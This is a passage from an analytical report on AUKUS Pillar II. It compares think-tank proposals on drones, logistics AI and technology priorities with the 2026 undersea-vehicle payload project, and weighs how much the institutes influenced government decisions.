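In *Impact and effort* (January 2026), Sophie Mayo, a non-resident fellow at the University of Sydney's United States Studies Centre, tried to identify the missing problems. Her brief borrows a method from commercial product development to look for options that would make a large difference for relatively little work. A high-impact option addresses a serious difficulty the partners would face in an Indo-Pacific conflict. A low-effort option uses technology that already exists or has a high technology readiness level, which measures how close a technology is to operational use on a scale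 from 1 to 9.

Mayo identifies three difficulties. China has built up larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, which she would offset with many cheap autonomous systems. China could also disrupt allied communications through jamming, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites, at a time when commanders may have only seconds to decide. In response, she suggests the Joint Fires Network, which US Indo-Pacific Command is developing to combine battlefield data using AI. The Americans have already demonstrated it in an exercise with Britain and Australia, and Mayo proposes trying it at Maritime Big Play.

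The third difficulty she identifies is supplying forces while an enemy attacks the supply lines. AI can already predict when equipment will need maintenance, spot bottlenecks and suggest other routes. She cites a planning tool that the US military introduced during the 1991 Gulf War, which helped heavy weapons reach Saudi Arabia three weeks early. She wants the next AUKUS innovation contest to deal with logistics.

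The brief also reports that the three defence ministers agreed in September 2024 on four operational problems to guide Pillar II projects, including supplying forces under attack. This weakens Dean and Nason's charge, because by mid-2025 Pillar II had problems to solve, at least on paper, though it lacked the projects and money to go with them.

Mayo limited her options to AI and autonomy before matching solutions to problems, so she could not have chosen a better interceptor or a larger fuel store. She is open about this and, unlike those who wanted to cut the list, says the other seven workstreams should continue. She assigns no readiness level to any of her options, and much of her evidence consists of official statements and examples from the US military alone. The Gulf War tool shows that AI can help one country plan a large movement of equipment, but three countries would first have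 to agree to share their supply data.

### Would an AUKUS Replicator pass the test?

Mayo's first recommendation is an AUKUS version of Replicator, the programme the Pentagon launched in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. The proposal does well on impact because the allies lack numbers, but it is much harder to call low-effort.

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official as saying that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the deadline. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) quotes a former director of the first phase as saying there were "thousands more on contract". Suitable designs evidently existed, but manufacturing and delivery took longer than planned.

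Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, put the cost of Replicator's first phase at about $1 billion over two years, more than a hundred times the prize money of the AUKUS maritime contest. They also note that Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Kathleen Hicks created Replicator as deputy defence secretary, so her favourable view of it is unsurprising, but the budget delays are on the public record. William Greenwalt, the critic of ITAR, had warned Congress in October 2023 that the normal procurement system could meet the timetable only in very limited circumstances.

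Mayo wants to start with advanced swarming, in which drones coordinate to carry out a mission, but its readiness is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service wrote in the same month that swarming would probably need further advances in AI or communications. The second batch of selections in Replicator's first phase included software meant to make it possible. The research service also questioned whether the systems chosen for Replicator had enough range for the Pacific and could cope with its weather, much as ASPI had doubted that Ukrainian-style drones would suit Australia.

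By the time Mayo's brief appeared, the Pentagon had moved the whole Replicator programme to a new group under Special Operations Command, as The Washington Times (2025) reported in November 2025. The Pentagon also said it had not used Replicator as a template for its procurement reforms. Mayo had hoped that an AUKUS version could build on Replicator's existing arrangements, which were now changing. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a further change, a separate military command for autonomous weapons that the Pentagon plans to establish by October 2027.

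Hicks and Sherman argue that the core of Replicator survives under other names, and funding requests support their argument. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked in October 2026 for about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, on top of the $53.6 billion for drones and related work in the regular budget request for 2027.

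Spending on this scale strengthens one of Mayo's arguments. If the United States wants millions of drones, factories in Britain and Australia could supply some of them, and production spread across three countries would be harder to knock out all at once. But the Pentagon can pursue such a programme without Pillar II, and Dean and Nason had already warned that national research programmes were crowding Pillar II out. An AUKUS Replicator would need its own budget and a shared procurement system, and Pillar II had neither when Mayo made the proposal.

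### Three ways of choosing

CSIS chose priorities mainly by technology area. Mayo began with operational problems and then looked for technology that was ready. Dean and Nason also combined these two tests but did not apply them to particular projects. The table shows how five candidates do on each test separately, using CSIS's three areas and Mayo's three problems.

| Candidate | Technology area | Operational problem | Readiness |
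|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap drones in large numbers | Yes, as autonomy | Yes, for numbers | Yes for the drones, less clearly for swarming |
| Hypersonic missiles | Yes, as long-range strike | No | No, since tests run to 2028 |
| Air-defence interceptors | Yes, though outside the eight workstreams | No, though they would protect Australian bases | Yes, since proven models are available |
| Logistics software | No | Yes, for supply under attack | Yes, since US agencies use it |
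| Quantum navigation | No, though it is on the governments' list | Possibly, where jamming blocks satellite signals | No |

Drones rank highest, which helps to explain why CSIS, ASPI and Mayo all include autonomy in their proposals. Whether the other candidates are chosen depends heavily on the test. CSIS would spend on hypersonic missiles and leave out logistics software, while Mayo would do the reverse. Any test that favoured quick results would probably exclude quantum technology, one of the original four areas.

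Readiness is the easiest test to apply, but the closer a product is to service, the less reason there is to develop it jointly, because an ally can buy it instead. Australia does not need Pillar II to order a proven interceptor. The test works better when the partners still have joint work to do, such as fitting one country's sensor to another's drone.

Starting from an operational problem is the best guard against this, since it requires the partners to say what they need from one another. But they would also have to agree on the problem, and they may not. Australia worries about long distances at sea, while Britain has to give much of its attention to Russia. CSIS chose areas that would be useful in both Europe and the Indo-Pacific, which makes agreement easier, but each country could still have a different weapon in mind. The governments later settled on something more specific, payloads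 and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, which the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* links to hunting submarines and clearing mines. This work falls under CSIS's heading of autonomy, but none of the institutes' proposals from 2025 and early 2026 had singled it out.

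## 2026: what the governments did, and how far the institutes influenced it

The three governments began to narrow Pillar II publicly in December 2025, after the Pentagon finished its review of AUKUS. The Pentagon endorsed the partnership, and its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the review had found ways to put AUKUS "on the strongest possible footing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Endorses Aukus Security Pact After Five-Month Review* (2025). The Pentagon had not published the findings when Exchange Monitor's *Pentagon completes AUKUS review, says agreement can move ‘full steam ahead’* (2025) appeared a few days later. Australia had received them, but Richard Marles, its deputy prime minister and defence minister, regarded the review as an American document and told reporters little more than that it was "granular" and "specific".

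The defence ministers met in Washington on 10 December. Their statement, the UK government's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting Trilateral Joint Statement* (2025), has one sentence on Pillar II, which says they discussed how to speed up its projects, "with particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives".

Marles went a little further at a press conference that day, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' transcript, *Doorstop, Washington D.C* (2025). When a journalist asked whether the partners had agreed to narrow the list of technologies, he said it was right to focus on particular projects and that the ministers had talked about "giving a sharpness" to Pillar II, but he named no projects. He also said that Pillar II had made a lot of progress, but that the governments did not talk about it enough, partly because some of it was secret.

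It is unclear whether the review recommended this change. In February 2026, the United States Studies Centre noted in its introduction to the podcast *Is AUKUS Pillar II a solution in need of a problem?* that comparatively little had emerged about how the review dealt with Pillar II.

*Congressional Support Key for Sustaining Momentum of U.S., UK, Australia Partnership* (CNAS, 2026), which first appeared in The Hill in February, cites funding and legislation for submarines as its main evidence of support. The defence spending bill for fiscal year 2026 set aside $27.2 billion for naval shipbuilding, including two Virginia-class submarines. The defence act for the same year was meant to help the three countries build submarines of that class together and to make it easier for their defence industries to collaborate. Only the provision on industry collaboration has an obvious use for Pillar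 II.

### The first signature project

The three ministers announced the first signature project at the US embassy in Singapore on 30 May 2026. The partners will develop payloads and enabling systems for uncrewed underwater vehicles. A payload is what the vehicle carries for its mission, such as a sonar, a mine or a torpedo.

The UK government fact sheet specifies that the payloads should work on each country's vehicles. The partners also plan shared standards and common control systems. This suits three governments that buy their equipment separately, because Australia can keep its Ghost Shark and Britain its own drones as long as the partners agree on how payloads connect to them.

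According to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026), the partners want the project to help them protect cables and pipelines, carry out surveillance and strikes, move supplies, fight submarines and ships, deal with mines, conduct electronic warfare and operate near contested coasts. Almost any underwater payload would serve at least one of these purposes, so the partners still have to decide which ones to build first.

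In the Australian Defence Ministers' *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), John Healey, the British defence secretary, promised more than £150 million. Marles said all three countries were putting "real money" behind the project, but neither he nor Pete Hegseth gave a sum. Britain's contribution alone, about US$200 million, is close to the entire US$252 million pool that CSIS had reported for joint hypersonic tests.

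The partners plan to start delivery in 2027, and Marles said the armed forces would have the new capability "next year". Healey conceded that under AUKUS the partners had "talked too much and delivered too little" for too long.

The ministers also promised to shorten the Excluded Technologies List, and the signature project may depend on that change. *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, points out that the list still covers classified payloads for uncrewed underwater vehicles and techniques for making the vehicles harder to detect. The most sensitive work on the project could therefore still need American licences, even though more than 700 British and Australian bodies had become authorised users. When the firm wrote on 1 June, the State Department had not published an amendment to shorten the list.

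### Trials and contracts

The partners had planned much of the year's work before they announced the project. In February, Naval Today's *AUKUS partners to turbocharge development of robotic, autonomous systems in 2026* (2026) described plans to test technology for anti-submarine warfare, maritime strike and seabed warfare. The partners also wanted a shared approach to command-and-control software so they could manage a growing variety of uncrewed vessels through one system.

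In the most notable trial, on 13 September, the British and US navies launched an inert Mk 48 torpedo from Excalibur, an experimental British underwater drone, at a British test range in Scotland. The Mk 48 is a heavy torpedo that the United States and Australia developed together. Rafidiarimanda explains that the main aim was to prove the interface between the weapon and the vehicle. The signature project has to solve this kind of problem, although finding and hitting a target would be a harder test. The trial came only 15 weeks after the announcement in Singapore, so the navies had probably started preparing before the announcement.

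On 19 October the Australian government revealed that it had been fitting payloads to two underwater drones, Ghost Shark and Speartooth, and to Bluebottle, an uncrewed surface vessel. The Defence Ministers said the vehicles could carry, for example, sea mines, aerial drones and caches of supplies. Some of the payloads were due to be used that week in Maritime Big Play Pacific, an exercise off Southern California. Singsit's *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (2026) reported that the exercise involved both crewed and autonomous systems. Naval Today published *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) in early November.

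It is hard to say how much of this belongs to the signature project. The Australian ministers said their payloads complemented it, and credited the work to Australia's navy, defence scientists, innovation agency and industry. They also said Australia had tested payloads with its partners at earlier Maritime Big Play exercises over three years. Australia plans to spend up to A$5.8 billion over the decade on autonomous and uncrewed undersea warfare, including A$1.7 billion on Ghost Sharks. This national programme would presumably continue without Pillar II.

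The 2025 innovation contest produced much smaller sums. In July 2026 Australia awarded A$6.2 million to three companies based there, according to *Australian firms win $4.3m in AUKUS undersea technology contracts* (Singsit, 2026). Britain had already announced its winners in Singapore. Squire Patton Boggs lists four, which share £3 million for work on controlling undersea systems and getting them to operate in teams. One is an American company near Boston, so at least some of the money went abroad. Britain's awards come to about a fiftieth of what it pledged to the signature project.

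### The latest assessments

CSIS marked the fifth anniversary of AUKUS the day after the torpedo trial. In *AUKUS Turns Five*, Edel (2026) credits the partnership with having "built the scaffolding for deterrence" and adds that it must now prove the scaffolding can bear weight. A year earlier, he and Abraham Denmark wrote that the partners had not yet produced a new trilateral capability. The new verdict sounds more favourable, but it covers AUKUS as a whole, including the submarines.

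Three days later CSIS (2026) held a panel with the people it called the "original architects" of AUKUS, and its announcement mentioned "meaningful progress". Because the panellists had helped design the partnership, they were not an obvious choice to judge it, though they could explain it better than most people.

ASPI published two assessments in the autumn. In *Undersea power* (2026), John Blaxland and Kate Rosengreen argue that Australia should judge AUKUS both by the submarines' cost and delivery dates and by whether the partnership is developing the people, industry, technology and infrastructure Australia needs for undersea operations before the first boat arrives. They want the government to publish a capability report so that Parliament can check this progress.

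Their underlying test is whether Australia will be more capable than it would have been without AUKUS. This is the right comparison, but it is hard to make. Ghost Shark, for example, would count as a success in any list of Australia's undersea capabilities, yet Anduril Australia developed it without American design input.

The second assessment, ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), came out on 3 December. Its author, Bryce Barros, is a non-resident fellow at the institute. He warns that successful experiments do not by themselves put equipment into service, and that Pillar II could generate a lot of activity without delivering much. He proposes a fixed sequence:

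1. The partners agree on an operational problem they share, and on what a solution must achieve.
2. They check whether they can meet those requirements with equipment they already have or plan to buy, by operating differently, or through better interoperability.
3. They direct experiments and innovation at whatever gap remains.

Suppose the partners wanted to protect a group of undersea cables. They would first agree on how quickly they needed to detect an intruder. Next they would work out whether existing patrol aircraft and sonobuoys could do this if the three countries shared their data. They would pay for a new sensor on an underwater drone only if the existing equipment could not do the job.

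The second step is the main advance on Sophie Mayo's brief of January 2026. Mayo also began with operational problems, but she had already limited the possible answers to AI and autonomy. Under Barros's sequence, the partners might find that they need a new data-sharing agreement or more of an existing missile rather than new technology.

Barros makes five recommendations for carrying out the sequence through existing AUKUS and national institutions. According to Newsroom America's *ASPI Report Calls for Common Decision Framework to Improve AUKUS Pillar 2* (2026), the central one is a common framework for decisions, built on operational scenarios that the partners write together. If they wrote them separately, each country could pick a scenario that justified what it already wanted to buy. But agreement may take time, given how much Australia's concerns differ from Britain's.

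He would measure success by how well a capability performs against the agreed requirements and how long it takes to get from an agreed need to first use. He considers both measures better than counting initiatives or demonstrations.

Outsiders cannot yet apply the first measure to the signature project, because the governments have not published detailed requirements. The second depends on the starting date. If the partners agreed on the need in May 2026 and deliver in 2027, they will have taken between 7 and 19 months, which would be quick. But Mayo reported that ministers had settled on four operational problems in September 2024. If the project answers one of those, the same delivery would take between 27 and 39 months. Unless the governments publish the date on which they agreed each need, they could choose whichever starting date makes delivery look faster.

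### Which recommendations the governments adopted

| Recommendation | Who made it | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from ITAR licensing | United States Studies Centre, 2023 | Adopted in 2024, with conditions and exclusions |
| A shorter Excluded Technologies List | Tom Corben of the United States Studies Centre, 2025 | Promised in May 2026; no amendment by 1 June |
| Fewer priorities | Dean and Nason, CNAS and CSIS, 2025 | Partly adopted: ministers chose to focus on particular projects but announced no cut to the eight workstreams |
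| A small number of flagship projects | Dean and Nason, and CSIS, 2025 | One announced in May 2026, with delivery due from 2027 |
| An AUKUS visa | CSIS, 2023 and 2025 | None announced |
| Special representatives of the American and Australian leaders | CSIS, 2025 | None announced; Britain already had one |
| A public annual report | CSIS, 2025 | None announced |
| A common fund | Dean and Nason, 2025 | None announced; countries still make separate pledges and awards |

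The evidence on the last four rows is mostly that ministers mentioned none of these ideas in their joint statements of December 2025 and May 2026. Much of Pillar II is secret, but governments could hardly keep a visa or a public report secret. People were also still asking for both in 2026, when a House of Commons committee proposed an AUKUS visa in April and ASPI called for its capability report in October. Funding is less clear, because the British fact sheet refers to "shared resourcing" for the signature project, which could equally mean pooled money or shared test ranges and staff.

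The governments adopted the advice that fitted work they were already doing, but they have not taken up the proposals to report regularly to outsiders on progress or to put national money under joint control.

### How much of this the institutes caused

The licence exemption is the policy the institutes are most likely to have influenced. William Greenwalt and Corben published their case for it in May 2023, and Congress took up the question within months and passed the exemption that December. Greenwalt also testified to Congress in October 2023, but the warning he is known to have given there concerned the Pentagon's Replicator drone programme.

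But the exemption differed from the general licences that he and Corben had proposed, and they later criticised it. Companies in Britain and Australia had also wanted relief since the 1990s, according to Esau. The institutes may have helped the exemption pass when it did, but they did not come up with the idea and had little success in shaping it.

The argument that the institutes influenced the later narrowing of Pillar II relies mainly on their authors' careers. The Strategist credits Abraham Denmark with a key role in establishing AUKUS under President Biden. Peter Dean and the two CNAS authors had also held official roles. People with this experience know whom to contact in government, and officials are likely to read their work.

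The same careers also weaken the case, because former officials bring the government's thinking with them. Denmark may have been publishing a view that his colleagues in the Pentagon already held. He and Edel note in their report that Australia and Britain had carried out non-public reviews of AUKUS. Marles dated the British one, by Stephen Lovegrove, to the end of 2024, about six months before Dean and Nason's article. If Lovegrove recommended a narrower Pillar II, the British government had that advice before any of the institutes' 2025 articles appeared.

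Business groups were asking too. In November 2025 two of them, the BCA and AmCham, published *Australia's AUKUS Pillar II Opportunity*, which recommends an AUKUS visa and an "optimal pathway" for Pillar II, modelled on the submarine plan. The Australian Industry Group's *Developing industry capability and partnerships for AUKUS Pillar 2* was explicitly meant to inform the Australian Department of Defence. CSIS had proposed the visa two years before the BCA and AmCham did, so it may have influenced other campaigners. If so, it has not helped much, because there is still no visa despite support from companies and British legislators.

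The choice of project is also evidence against the institutes having had a large role. It falls under autonomy, only one of the three areas that CSIS had proposed. Some of the payloads may be weapons, but nothing in the plan resembles the missile programmes that CSIS had in mind, and the plan does not include air defence.

The project better fits the advice of Dean and Nason, who wanted a few programmes close to regular procurement but had not named any. The governments had been planning trials of underwater vehicles since 2022. By 2026 this work was one of the areas where the three countries had the most to show jointly, and ministers who wanted results within a year had few better options.

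The institutes probably had more effect on the public argument. In December 2025 a journalist asked Marles whether Pillar II would be "narrowed down", as CNAS, CSIS and the United States Studies Centre had been urging since the summer. Six months later Healey said publicly that AUKUS had delivered too little. None of the three ministers credited an institute in their remarks in Singapore, and Healey had a political reason to contrast the current governments with earlier ones. Still, repeated criticism from people who supported AUKUS must have made it harder to present another round of working groups as progress.

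The evidence of influence would be better if a government accepted advice it had little wish to follow. Two good examples of such advice are the annual report, which would expose delays, and the common fund, which would require the governments to give up some control over money. The governments have announced neither.
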